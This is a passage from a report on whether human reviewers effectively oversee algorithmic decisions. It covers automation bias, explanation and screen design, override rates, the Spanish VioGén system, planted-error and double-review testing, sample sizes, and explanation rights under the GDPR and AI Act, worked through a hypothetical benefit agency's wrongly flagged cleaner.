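Workers were better at noticing risks the tool had missed. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those that should have scored higher, and about 30 per cent of the others. The investigations supported their judgement, as social workers accepted for services more than half of the investigated families whose displayed score was too low, compared with 15 per cent of the others in that range.

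Reviewers followed 57 per cent of the mistaken labels, but they were not necessarily just obeying the machine. The recalculated score is also only an estimate, and a caller may have described a real danger that no database contained. The county investigated around 45 per cent of calls overall, so many of the investigations that followed a mistaken label were probably justified.

The workers had information and experience that the benefit agency's reviewers may lack. They knew what the caller had said and could look up the family's history in the county's own database, where the entries that the tool had counted as zero were correct. They had also learned to decide calls before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues think these conditions helped, but they could not vary them to find out, and they wonder whether workers hired later would do as well.

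Access to the database would not be enough in the cleaner's case. The Allegheny tool miscounted correct records, but the cleaner's employer entered the wages in the wrong month, so the agency's database contains the same error as the model's data. Instead of the hotline call, the reviewer would need the payslip or the employer's telephone number to check the entry.

In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, a later field experiment, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) also found that professionals were not easily swayed. They worked with a selective American university during its 2021–22 admissions season. They built two models that were about equally accurate overall but gave more than 70 per cent of applicants different scores on a ten-point scale. For each of 19,545 applications, they randomly chose which model's score the admissions officers would see. A more favourable score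 did not meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission.

The admissions officers also had essays, recommendation letters and information about the applicant's background, and the university used the scores as a rough guide to which applications deserved early attention. The radiologists saw an answer to the exact question they had to decide. That may explain part of the difference, but the studies differ in too many other ways to be sure. The admissions experiment also doesn't show that the officers decided well, and a score that hardly affects decisions can't improve them much.

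### Judging before or after seeing the result

In a judge-first procedure, the reviewer reads the file and records a provisional decision. The screen then shows the model's result, and the reviewer can revise the decision. The model cannot influence the first reading, and comparing the provisional and final decisions shows how often it changed the reviewer's mind.

Reviewers who judge a case before seeing the machine's result may cling to their first answer. This may replace some automation bias with its opposite, algorithm aversion, the tendency to disregard a machine's result even when it is right.

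A milder method is to slow people down. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier experiment with "cognitive forcing", such as making people wait before seeing the AI's explanation. The participants accepted fewer wrong predictions, but also fewer correct ones. Their opinions were a poor guide to what worked, so the agency should not choose a screen just by asking reviewers which one they like.

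The benefit agency's reviewers receive only flagged claims, so they know the model has flagged a claim before they open the file. Mixing in 200 unflagged claims a month would take about 67 hours at 20 minutes each, and ten out of every eleven files would still be flagged. The reviewer's first judgement would be independent of the score and the reason for the flag, but knowing that the claim was probably flagged could still influence it.

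Having the reviewer judge the file before seeing the model's result would also do little for the cleaner if the file contained only the wage report. The agency could use this procedure when the file includes evidence the model has not used. It could perhaps also use it for a random tenth of the other files, to see how much the model's result sways its staff.

### A score, a category or only the evidence

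A score shows the reviewer how strongly the model flags a case. In Allegheny County, the share of investigated calls that did not lead to services fell from 63 to 56 per cent after the county introduced its tool. Other changes between the two periods may have contributed, but the drop suggests that a score can help people choose the right cases even when some scores are wrong.

A category is quicker to read than a score but hides differences. If "high risk" starts at 0.9, claims scoring 0.89 and 0.91 get different labels although they are almost equally suspicious, while claims scoring 0.91 and 0.99 get the same one. Reviewers can also defer too much to the label. In 2017 the police in Durham, England, began using a tool that classed suspects as having a low, moderate or high risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decision about custody or rehabilitation, but the EDPS reports that they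 frequently followed the tool. The case does not show whether they would have followed a numerical score less often. The EDPS advises organisations whose staff rely heavily on recommendations to treat the system as though it were deciding by itself.

The agency could also show the reviewer only the evidence. The reviewer then has to form a view, but can't use what the model has correctly detected. That loss matters most where the model is more accurate than the reviewer. In the experiments pooled by Vaccaro and colleagues, this is also where adding a person tended to make the results worse.

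The score was needed to put the cleaner's claim on the list, but the reviewer now needs to know which record to check. The agency could show "wages in March are double the usual amount" next to the payroll entries and the payslip, and leave the 0.95 off the screen. This won't work for every claim, because a model can reach a high score by combining dozens of small signals. In those cases, the agency should tell the reviewer on the screen that no single record explains the flag, so that the reviewer doesn't mistake one signal for the reason.

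### Expressing uncertainty

The EDPS recommends that systems give reviewers confidence scores. Dratsch similarly suggests showing the probability of each result, according to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA).

There is some evidence that showing reviewers the machine's result helps. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), Bansal, Wu and colleagues recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether reviews of beers and books were positive or negative, or to answer questions from the American law school admission test. They chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as people. On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82 per cent of the time, the AI 84 per cent, and people who saw the AI's answer and its confidence 89 per cent. The combination also did better than either alone on the other two tasks, although the gain on the book reviews was small.

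Bansal and colleagues first had to correct the AI's confidence figures for the reviews because they were poorly calibrated. The agency would have to do the same. If 120 of every 200 claims with scores around 0.9 are irregular, as in the earlier example, a screen that shows "90 per cent" overstates the chance of an irregularity by half. An accurate screen would show "About 6 in 10 claims with this score were irregular".

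Showing the reviewer how often that kind of flag has been false would be even more useful. In the earlier example of 100 flags for a doubled wage, 80 came from late payroll entries. A reviewer who reads "80 of the last 100 flags like this were false" has a good reason to ring the cleaner's employer, whereas one who reads "0.95" may think a call would be a waste of time. The agency must take these figures from claims it has checked with employers, not from its reviewers' past suspensions.

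### When an explanation helps

An explanation is supposed to let the reviewer see whether the model's result has a sound basis. In experiments, explanations have often failed to help reviewers, and some have made errors worse. A later section covers the claimant's own right to an explanation.

Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021), in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, tested 220 American clinicians who prescribe antidepressants. Each clinician read 17 short case descriptions and chose a drug for each one. Five cases came without a recommendation, eight with a correct one and four with a wrong one. The researchers had made up the recommendations. A panel of experts had rated each drug for each case as a best choice (1 point), a fair choice (0.5) or a worst choice (0), and the clinicians averaged 0.357 without a recommendation.

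| Explanation shown with the recommendation | Average score when it was correct | Average score when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| A sentence with no useful content | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Four facts from the patient's history | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Relevant prescribing rules | 0.390 | 0.327 |

Wrong recommendations lowered the average to 0.299 overall, while correct ones did not reliably improve it. Clinicians did worst when a wrong recommendation came with four facts from the patient's history, although chance may account for some of the differences between explanations. In the cleaner's case, such facts might be "income doubled in March" and "two employers". Both fit the records, but they make the suspension look better supported than it is.

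The clinicians did not notice the effect on themselves. Their average confidence was 3.62 out of 5 with a wrong recommendation and 3.67 with none, so asking reviewers how sure they are would probably not reveal when the model had misled them. Distrusting the model did not ensure good judgement either. Clinicians who called themselves extremely familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug 5 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for those with no familiarity, but greater familiarity was associated with lower accuracy.

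Bansal and colleagues also tested explanations. For the reviews, the screen highlighted words or phrases that supported the AI's answer. For the law school questions, it gave a short written argument. Neither improved overall accuracy compared with showing the AI's confidence alone. On the beer reviews and the law school questions, an explanation of the AI's preferred answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, it did not make people less accurate when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most people could see the AI's mistakes for themselves.

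Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that such results depend on how much work it takes to check an explanation. In five experiments, 731 participants looked for the right exit from a maze with help from a simulated AI that was right 80 per cent of the time. Some saw only the suggested exit, while others also saw the suggested path drawn on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

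Showing people the drawn path made no difference in small and medium mazes, but in the largest, a grid of 50 by 50 squares, they accepted fewer wrong answers when they saw it. Following a line until it hits a wall is much quicker than solving a maze of that size. A written list of moves, such as "left, up, right", was harder to check than a line. Explanations that were easier to check reduced overreliance further, and so did higher pay for correct answers.

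This largely reconciles the two sets of experiments. Highlighted words in a beer review do not prove that the whole review is positive, so a person still has to read the review to check the AI. In the maze task, a person can see the AI's error in the line it draws. However, the researchers designed these explanations to expose every mistake, which real explanations rarely do.

For a benefit claim, a good explanation should therefore direct the reviewer to evidence that is quick to check and could prove the model wrong. "Income anomaly" gives the reviewer nothing to check. "Wages doubled in March" leads to a record that appears to support the model's mistake. "Wages doubled in March; the payslip shows the dates of the work" leads to evidence that could clear the cleaner in a minute. If the agency has no payslip, the screen could offer a button that requests one and keeps the payment going.

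A language model could write a full paragraph for each flag, perhaps concluding that the cleaner's income shows "a pattern consistent with undeclared work". *Augmentation or erosion?* raises the concern that fluent, assured text conveys more confidence than the result deserves, but it found no study that tested this directly. But written summaries can help. In Hossain and colleagues' 2026 test of approval screens for AI agents, people approved the fewest unsafe requests when the screen summarised the combined effect of the agent's steps.

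One precaution is to show the reviewer the evidence against the flag as well as the evidence for it. Bansal and colleagues tried highlighting evidence for both answers when the AI was unsure. People then followed the AI less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. A reviewer who doubts a flag would therefore still need a way to find the right answer, which the agency would have to provide.

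### The effort of disagreeing

If people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit, as Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest, small obstacles on the screen can affect many decisions. Suppose a reviewer can confirm a flag with one click but must fill in a five-minute form to clear it. Someone who clears six of the day's ten files spends half an hour on forms that a less careful colleague avoids by confirming all ten.

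Allegheny County deliberately made it harder to disagree with its tool by requiring a supervisor's approval. Before the county introduced the tool, workers investigated 58 per cent of the calls that would have qualified for the "mandatory" label, and afterwards they investigated 71 per cent. The approval requirement probably accounts for some of that increase and the information in the score for the rest, but the study can't separate the two effects.

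A county may reasonably prefer a needless investigation to missing a child in danger. In the benefit agency, the harmful mistake is usually a wrongful suspension, and a payment can continue while someone checks. The agency should therefore put any extra step before "suspend", for example by requiring the reviewer to open a payslip or record a call to the employer. It should not preselect an option. Tired reviewers may start clearing real irregularities to avoid the extra step, so the agency must also check a sample of cleared claims.

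### When people follow the machine selectively

Reviewers can also show selective adherence, which means they follow a result when it matches a stereotype they hold and question it when it does not.

Experiments published in 2023 tested whether people defer more to an algorithm than to a human expert. Participants saw predictions of teachers' performance that contradicted other evidence, some from an algorithm and others from a human expert. They did not defer more to the algorithm, so there was no sign of automation bias. But they were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance from either source when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. A further experiment with Dutch civil servants did not find this pattern, but it took place soon after a scandal over discrimination in childcare benefits, which may have made them more cautious.

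Evidence from real decisions is mixed too. Lee and colleagues summarise a study of a bail reform in Kentucky that gave judges a recommended default based on a risk score. Judges overrode the default to impose harsher conditions more often for Black defendants than for comparable white defendants, which widened the racial gap in detention. Another study found that call workers in Allegheny County reduced the gap between the investigation rates for Black and white children from 20 per cent under the algorithm alone to 9 per cent. The Joint Research Centre's hiring and lending experiment found that participants' own preferences mattered about equally with and without the system.

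Selective adherence can lead to unequal treatment even when the model is fair. Suppose the agency's model wrongly flags 500 native-born and 500 foreign-born claimants from groups of equal size, so a test of the model finds no difference. If reviewers then clear 300 of the native-born claimants but only 200 of the foreign-born ones, 200 native-born and 300 foreign-born claimants wrongly lose their benefit. The reviewers could still cite a risk score to support every suspension.

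The model and the reviewer may also share a prejudice because both draw on the same people's judgment. Participants in a workshop described in AlgoSoc's *Interactive workshop* (2025) examined one system from healthcare and one from welfare, and observed that both seemed to reinforce the biases of the people who were supposed to check them, because developers had built the systems on those people's intuitions. The agency's model learned from investigators who had looked at foreign-born claimants more often. A reviewer trained by the same investigators could easily find its flags convincing.

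The agency could hide names and birthplaces from the reviewer until the reviewer has recorded a decision, as it could for the people who label old files. It would also have to remove them from letters and payslips, and a claimant's accent may still be noticeable on the telephone. A more reliable sign of unequal treatment is a difference between groups in the share of false flags that reviewers clear, counted from claims checked with employers.

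## Testing whether the oversight works

Even if the benefit agency gives its reviewers time, authority and a good screen, it may still not know whether they catch false flags like the cleaner's. The EDPS calls oversight effective only if it has a tangible, positive effect on outcomes, for example by preventing harm. The override rate, the share of cases in which a reviewer departs from the system's result, is the easiest figure to collect because the logs already contain it, but it doesn't measure whether the reviewers were right to depart from the result.

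### What police overrides in Spain show

Police in most of Spain have used a system called VioGén since 2007 to judge how likely a woman is to suffer further violence from a partner or former partner. When she reports an attack, an officer answers 35 questions about known risk factors. The software adds up the weighted answers and rates the risk as negligible, low, medium, high or extreme. A woman rated at low risk mainly gets follow-up calls, while one rated at extreme risk can get a guard around the clock.

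Officers kept VioGén's automatic rating in 95 per cent of cases, according to Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022). Eticas, which audits algorithms, had no access to the system's data and took this figure from a 2014 study. In 2024, officials still put the rate at about 95 per cent, according to The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her*, a reprint of a New York Times investigation.

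The figure shows that the questionnaire and the formula determined the rating in nearly every case, so most of their errors probably went uncorrected. It does not show that officers agreed with the ratings they kept, because they could raise a rating but not lower one they thought too high. Officers also answered the questions, so they could influence the result without recording an override, as Polish job-centre clerks could.

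Eticas also writes at one point that 95 per cent of police officers left the score unchanged, which is a different claim. Every officer might override one rating in 20, or a few officers might make all the overrides while the rest never question the system. The agency should therefore calculate the override rate for each reviewer as well as for the whole team.

Above all, the override rate does not show how many of the ratings that officers kept were wrong. The software made mistakes. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (2020) reports that VioGén's developers measured the tool's accuracy at between 0.658 and 0.8. This is the probability that the tool gives a higher score to a woman who is attacked again than to one who is not, so 0.5 is no better than chance. According to the Interior Ministry, 8 per cent of women rated at negligible risk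 and 14 per cent of those rated at low risk reported further harm.

The New York Times also found the ratings of 98 women whose partners or former partners later killed them, and 55 had been rated negligible or low risk. The ministry objected that some of the killings happened more than a year after the first assessment and that a different partner committed others. In figures that Eticas reproduces for 2015 to 2021, between 87 and 94 per cent of active cases had one of these two ratings. Women with higher ratings made up a small share of active cases but 43 of the 98 deaths, which suggests that they were in greater danger. The comparison is rough because the two sets of figures cover different periods.

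An override rate does not distinguish an officer who keeps a rating after talking to the neighbours from one who keeps it without asking anyone. In January 2022, Lobna Hemid's husband beat her with a piece of a broken shoe rack. The police accepted a low risk rating, and he killed her seven weeks later. Neighbours who had heard her screams told a newspaper that the police had not interviewed them.

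Spain introduced VioGén 2 in 2025, with new risk indicators and recalibrated algorithms, according to the Ministry of Territorial Policy and Democratic Memory (2025). *AI that suggests solutions* (Sanz Gallardo, 2026) adds that VioGén 2 no longer has a "no risk" category. The paper still cites the 95 per cent figure, but that dates from 2014 and cannot show how officers treat the new ratings.

### Why the same override rate can be good or bad

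Suppose the agency's system proposes to pay or suspend in 1,000 cases, and 50 of its proposals are wrong. Two teams of reviewers each override 50 proposals, so both have an override rate of 5 per cent.

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposals corrected | 40 | 5 |
| Wrong proposals left in place | 10 | 45 |
| Right proposals overturned | 10 | 45 |
| Wrong decisions at the end | 20 | 90 |

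Without a reviewer, 50 decisions would be wrong. Team A's overrides reduce that number to 20, while Team B's raise it to 90. Team B still finds errors more often than chance, since 50 random overrides would hit only two or three.

When there are only two possible decisions, every override either corrects an error or creates one. The number of wrong final decisions is therefore the number of wrong proposals, minus the overrides that correct an error, plus the overrides that create one. For Team A that is 50 − 40 + 10 = 20. Reviewers reduce errors only if more than half of their overrides are right.

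This calculation treats both kinds of error as equally bad. The agency may reasonably decide that wrongly suspending one household is worse than wrongly paying several, in which case it should count the two kinds of error separately. A team that clears many flags could be worth having even if some of the cleared claims are irregular.

No override rate is right for every system. If only 5 of the 1,000 proposals were wrong, a perfect team would override 0.5 per cent of them, and a target of 5 per cent would force it to override at least 45 correct proposals. It is more useful to treat a change in the rate as a warning. Eticas cites an observation that Spanish officers relied more on the automatic ratings when the Covid-19 pandemic increased their workload. If the agency's rate halves in the month the director raises the number of flags, someone should find out whether the model improved or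 the reviewers ran out of time.

### Comparing results with and without the reviewer

To fill in a table like the one above for real cases, the agency needs to know what the system proposed, what the reviewer decided and what the right answer was. AESIA advises organisations to log the system's proposal and the person's final action. The agency would then draw a random sample of cases and establish the right answer for each from payslips and information from employers. The test does not require leaving any household without a reviewer, because the logged proposal shows what would have happened without one.

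The sample must include cases in which the reviewer agreed with the system. An agency that examines only overrides would see Team A's 40 corrections and 10 mistakes, but not the 10 errors the team missed.

Chance can easily produce a small improvement. Suppose reviewers corrected 12 wrong proposals and overturned 8 right ones, a net gain of four. Only those 20 cases matter to the comparison, because the reviewers didn't change the result in the others. Coin tosses would do at least as well in the 20 cases about a quarter of the time, though they would practically never match Team A's 40 out of 50. The agency would therefore need a larger sample before it could credit these reviewers with the improvement.

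The comparison is much harder where the decision changes what happens next. If the police guard a woman rated at extreme risk and nobody attacks her, the rating may have been too high or the protection may have prevented an attack. Martínez Garay (2025), in *Tres sistemas de policía predictiva en España*, accepts that protection probably explains part of the gap between high ratings and later attacks. Eticas refers to researchers who rule out a control group for legal, ethical and social reasons, since it would mean leaving women unprotected to see what happened. The benefit agency can make the comparison more easily, because suspending the payment doesn't change the dates on which the cleaner worked.

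### Planting known errors

Airports test their security screeners with software that occasionally adds an image of a gun or a bomb to the X-ray of a real bag. The screener responds as if the threat were real, and the software then reveals that the image was artificial. Because the airport knows which threats it planted, it can calculate the share that screeners catch.

The agency could do the same by planting errors in benefit claims. It might take an old claim that it has verified with the employer, record one month's wages under the next month and add a flag for undeclared work. A reviewer who suspends the payment has missed the error. Anthropic used the same method when it planted dangerous commands among its testers' permission requests.

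AESIA calls this a "forced error" mode and recommends it both for testing a system before release and for training staff. In one example, a system for granting aid proposes an amount that does not fit a family's income and needs. The official has to notice the error, mark the proposal as wrong and give the correct range.

The guide would allow forced errors only in a test environment, because in live use they could cause real errors. This rule is sensible for insulin doses, but reviewers who know about a test may read more carefully than usual. Airports can plant artificial threats in live work because the screener is told at once that the threat was artificial and can check the bag again. The agency could do something similar by adding invented households to the normal queue, provided that the software cannot send letters or change payments for them. It should tell reviewers that it adds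 invented cases, but not when.

Suppose reviewers catch 60 of 100 planted errors. Their true catch rate may not be exactly 60 per cent, because another 100 files would give a slightly different result. The usual margin for a 95 per cent interval is 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or about 0.10, so the true rate probably lies between 50 and 70 per cent. The agency would need four times as many files to halve the margin.

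The result can be used to assess the team but not individual reviewers. If each of the ten reviewers saw ten of the planted errors, one who caught six could have a true detection rate anywhere between about 31 and 83 per cent, which is too wide a range for an appraisal. A test with 100 files is also too small to show whether a training course worked. If the team caught 60 of 100 errors before the course and 70 of 100 after it, chance could still explain the difference. To have a four-in-five chance of confirming an improvement from 60 to 70 per cent, the agency would need about 350 planted errors before the course and another 350 after it.

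A reviewer with a high catch rate can also make decisions worse overall. Someone who rejects every proposal catches all 100 planted errors, so the test must include files with correct proposals as well. Suppose reviewers catch 60 per cent of wrong proposals and overturn 5 per cent of right ones. In the earlier example, they would correct 30 of the 50 wrong proposals but wrongly overturn about 48 of the 950 right ones. That leaves 68 wrong decisions, more than the 50 without a reviewer. When errors are rare, even a low rate of mistaken overrides can outweigh the benefit. These reviewers would reduce the total only if they overturned less than about 3 per cent of right proposals.

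Planted errors also test only whether reviewers catch the kinds of faults that were planted. If the agency plants only doubled wages, reviewers will learn to look for doubled wages, and their score will rise while they go on missing merged records. The planted errors should therefore be drawn from real mistakes uncovered by appeals and audits, and the mix should change over time. They should also be about as rare as errors in real work, because people tend to miss what they are looking for more often when it is rare.

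### Having two people decide the same case

In independent double review, a second person decides a case without seeing the first person's decision or, ideally, the model's result. The agency could use double review on a sample of cases to measure how much its reviewers miss. By contrast, the two-person rule for remote biometric identification in Article 14 of the AI Act works as a safeguard in each case.

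When two reviewers check the same files, the overlap between their findings can be used to estimate how many errors both missed. Suppose that, in 500 files, the first reviewer finds 30 wrong proposals and the second finds 24, including 18 that the first also found. Employers confirm that all of these proposals are wrong. The second reviewer found 18 of the first reviewer's 30 errors, or 60 per cent. If the second reviewer also found 60 per cent of all the errors, there are 40 in total. Together the reviewers found 36, so both missed about four. Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake from two catches.

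The estimate depends on the two reviewers missing errors independently. Suppose another 20 files contain an error that nobody can see without calling the employer. Both reviewers miss all 20, their overlap stays the same, and the estimate is still 40 when the true number is 60. The agency can avoid this by giving the second reviewer better evidence, such as a payslip or a call to the employer, for at least part of the sample.

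A second decision-maker who relies on the first result does not check it. In 2016, VioGén rated Stefany González Escarraman's risk as negligible after her husband had punched and choked her. The next day she asked a court for a restraining order. The judge refused, citing the rating and the husband's lack of a criminal record. Her husband killed her about a month later. The Star reports that her family won a case against the state in 2020 over its failure to assess the risk and protect her properly.

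### How many cases to check

Before planning a sample, the agency has to decide what it wants to learn. The least demanding aim is to find out whether any errors get past the reviewers. If 1 per cent of final decisions are wrong, a random sample of 299 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one wrong decision, because the chance that all 299 are right is 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5 per cent.

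A sample drawn from all cases will contain too few people from a small group to show how the group fares. If people with several jobs make up 5 per cent of cases, a sample of 299 includes about 15 of them. If 1 per cent of decisions about them are wrong, the chance of finding at least one error among those 15 is 1 − 0.99¹⁵, or 14 per cent. The agency would most likely find no errors and could wrongly conclude that the group was being treated correctly.

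| Share of decisions that are wrong | Cases needed for a 95% chance of including an error | Random sample needed to include that many from a group forming 5% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 1,180 |
| 2% | 149 | 2,980 |
| 1% | 299 | 5,980 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 11,960 |

The agency can avoid the large numbers in the last column if it can identify the group in its records. Wage reports show who has two employers, so the agency can draw 299 cases directly from those claimants. To identify claimants by disability or ethnic origin, it would have to meet the conditions in Article 4a of the AI Act.

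These samples are big enough to include an error, but the person who rechecks the files still has to recognise it. If that person notices only 60 per cent of errors, 299 cases give an 83 per cent chance of finding one, and the agency would need 498 cases to get back to 95 per cent.

If a reliable check of 299 cases finds no errors, the agency can be fairly confident that the error rate is below 1 per cent. With 100,000 claims a month, that could still mean almost 1,000 wrong decisions a month. Finding one error does not show how common errors are. To compare groups properly, the agency needs enough errors in each group to calculate a rate. It also needs to know what share of those errors reviewers corrected.

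Nobody outside the organisation can make such comparisons without data. Martínez Garay found signs that VioGén protected women born outside Spain less well from both further attacks and homicide. The evidence was incomplete because the ministry publishes little, so the study calls on the ministry to investigate and does not claim to have proved discrimination. It also recommends that Spain publish anonymised records, as Catalonia does for RisCanvi, a tool that assesses prisoners' risk of reoffending.

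### Checklists and experiments

The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) quotes a British government survey in which 84 per cent of organisations using AI said that they checked its outputs, 67 per cent reported significant checking, and only 2 per cent reported no oversight. These figures are self-reported, and a team like Team B could truthfully give the same answer as Team A.

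*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, a 2025 position paper, compares two ways to check compliance with Article 14 of the AI Act. With a checklist, an inspector confirms that measures such as a stop button, suitable training and a warning about relying too much on the system are in place. In an empirical test, overseers work with the system for a set time while researchers measure whether the overseers detect wrong outputs, intervene when necessary and override correctly.

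A checklist costs little, and two inspectors will usually get the same answers. It can also show, without an experiment, that something essential is missing. For example, if reviewers have no way to release a payment, they cannot protect the cleaner. But the benefit agency could meet every requirement on the checklist and still catch only 60 of 100 planted errors. Adding more requirements would not solve this, because inspectors could always think of others, such as the reviewer's skills, the length of a shift or the number of breaks.

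Empirical tests measure the outcome the law is meant to achieve, but they need people who can design and interpret experiments. Results from one workplace may not apply to another, since supervising a self-driving car requires constant attention while reviewing job applications requires ethical judgement. It is also unclear how often to repeat a test. The benefit agency's result could be out of date once the model is updated or three experienced reviewers leave.

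The paper suggests combining a checklist with empirical testing, for example by starting with the checklist and adding a test where the answers are unclear. That seems right for systems with modest effects. For suspensions of housing benefit, the agency should do some empirical testing even if the checklist looks perfect, because an agency with well-documented but ineffective reviewers would also have a perfect checklist.

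Inspectors also lack an agreed standard to test against. The paper warns that without one, organisations could present almost any arrangement as compliant and later justify it as the best possible. The European standard meant to fill part of this gap, EN 18229-1, covers logging, transparency and human oversight. It was still under development in February 2026, according to VDE's *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026). VDE, a German technology association, expects it to become a harmonised standard. Under the AI Act, a system that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers, once the EU has published a reference to the standard in its Official Journal.

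The topics that VDE lists for EN 18229-1 include how oversight fits into risk management, how providers build it into the system, what measures deployers take, and what the instructions must specify about the skills of the people in charge. The list does not include a minimum catch rate. A single figure for every system would make little sense, since missing 40 per cent of errors could be tolerable in a tool that sorts letters but disastrous in one that sets insulin doses. The standard could still require organisations to choose a figure, justify it and test for it. Until it does, the agency can put such a figure in its contract with the software company and in its own fundamental rights impact assessment.

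### Should an agency have to prove that oversight works first?

Ben Green, an American scholar of technology and public policy, examined 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms and argued in 2022 that the policies have two flaws. First, they assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, although research suggests that people often cannot. Second, if human oversight does not work, requiring it gives legitimacy to faulty algorithms without fixing them. Officials and the public feel safe enough to adopt an algorithm, and the agency and its supplier can blame the human overseer when the algorithm causes harm.

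This could happen in the benefit agency when it buys the model. Suppose a member of parliament asks whether a model whose flags are mostly false should influence anyone's rent. The director answers that a trained reviewer checks every flag, and the objection loses its force. But if nobody has tested the reviewers, the director is only assuming that they catch the false flags, and the question about the model remains unanswered.

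Martínez Cristóbal (2026), in *El Estado algorítmico y la abdicación del criterio humano*, reaches a similar conclusion about VioGén and RisCanvi. The article argues that where an institution does not protect officials who disagree with the software, their involvement becomes a "legitimising fiction" that makes the result look lawful and shifts the blame to them. Because the article relies on legal and sociological literature and earlier audits, it explains why oversight could fail in this way but does not measure how often it does.

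Green would reverse the order. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review this justification, and the agency could adopt the system only after democratic approval. The agency would therefore bear the burden of proof, rather than a claimant who has already lost a payment.

Johann Laux, who helped draw the distinction between constitutive and corrective oversight, proposed "institutionalised distrust" in 2023. He starts from the same evidence that overseers make mistakes, lack skills or have bad incentives, but treats this as a normal problem of government. Democracies guard against officials' failures by limiting terms of office, making officials give reasons, dividing decisions among several people and letting courts review the result. Laux argues that human oversight of AI needs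 similar arrangements. For the agency, that might mean rotating reviewers between teams, requiring written reasons, having a panel decide disputed cases and publishing the results of tests with planted errors.

The two proposals complement each other fairly well. Green's evidence would show whether the reviewers can do the job when the system starts, and Laux's arrangements would help reveal when they stop doing it. Neither proposal removes the practical objections to testing.

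One difficulty is the staff time that testing takes. If verifying a case with the employer takes an hour, a sample of 299 takes 299 hours, more than a fifth of the monthly working time of the agency's ten reviewers. A quarterly test would take about 7 per cent of their time. That is a real burden, but a modest one for an agency that can stop people's rent money. A town that decides 60 cases a month would need about five months to collect 299. It might have to pool results with other towns that use the same product, and accept that their reviewers may differ.

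Testing is harder when there is no ground truth, meaning no reliable right answer to compare a decision with. The agency can usually find out when someone worked, but whether a sister who came to nurse a dying parent counts as part of the household may be a matter of judgement. Fairness is harder still to test, because different definitions of it can conflict. If the agency cannot say what a wrong decision would look like, it has a weak basis for claiming that its reviewers prevent wrong decisions. In such cases it can have several experienced people decide separately and see how far they agree. It can also test the parts that do have a right answer, such as whether the reviewer asked for the missing evidence and considered the claimant's explanation.

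The last objection is that requiring proof of effective oversight before a system is used could delay its benefits. The Spanish government says repeat attacks have fallen from 40 to about 15 per cent of gender violence cases since 2007. Martínez Garay considers the official claims of improvement consistent with the available data, although it is hard to know what would have happened without VioGén. If the system did help, requiring Spain to prove the quality of its oversight first could have left some women unprotected in the meantime.

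The benefit agency loses much less by waiting. It can run the model for three months without suspending anyone's benefits, have its reviewers record what they would decide on the flagged claims, and check a sample with employers. Households keep their money during the trial, and the agency risks some overpayments that it may be able to recover later. The case for requiring proof in advance is therefore stronger for systems that take something away from people than for those that bring help they would not otherwise get.

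## Letting affected people and the public correct the system

Even reviewers who do well in tests miss some false flags. Suppose the housing benefit agency has suspended the cleaner's payments. The cleaner knows that the March wages covered two months, but can use that knowledge only after learning of the decision, finding out the reason and reaching someone who can change it.

### Notice and explanation

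The letter should come before the suspension. With 14 days' notice, the cleaner can send a payslip while the rent money keeps coming. EU law on good administration gives people a right to be heard before an authority takes a measure that harms them. The GDPR also requires organisations to tell people that they make solely automated decisions, but a general privacy notice can do this, and the cleaner may have received one years ago. In the UK, the safeguards include telling people about the significant decisions an organisation has taken about them.

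The cleaner cannot respond to a letter that mentions only an "irregularity". In the case of CK, an Austrian customer, the EU's highest court considered what information people can demand. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a mobile phone company refused CK a 10-euro-a-month contract because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet, even though CK's score was good. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had not given CK meaningful information about the logic involved, but the court that had to enforce this ruling was unsure what the firm should provide.

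According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on its judgment in C-203/22, the organisation must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because most people could not understand it. It may help to say how much different data would have changed the result. For the cleaner, this could read: "Your employer reported 2,400 euros for March, twice the usual amount. With 1,200 euros, the system would not have flagged your claim." The cleaner would then see that the March figure was wrong. "With one job instead of two, the system would not have flagged your claim" might be equally true, but it would give the cleaner nothing to correct.

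A company cannot avoid these obligations by calling its method a trade secret. It must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see.

This GDPR right applies to solely automated decisions, so an agency whose reviewers take a meaningful part may have fewer obligations to the cleaner. Article 86 of the AI Act covers part of that gap. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* page, for most high-risk systems listed in Annex III, people can ask the deployer to explain the main elements of a decision based on the system's output and the system's role in it. This right applies only if the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

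AlgoSoc expects Article 86 to have limited practical effect, because it covers only high-risk systems and does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right. The European consumer organisation BEUC wants explanations that let people challenge a decision effectively (*Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making*, 2026). Being told that "an AI system supported the caseworker" would hardly help the cleaner do that. The cleaner would also be unwise to rely on Article 86 yet, because the EU has postponed the high-risk rules.

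### The cleaner's reply and the second reviewer

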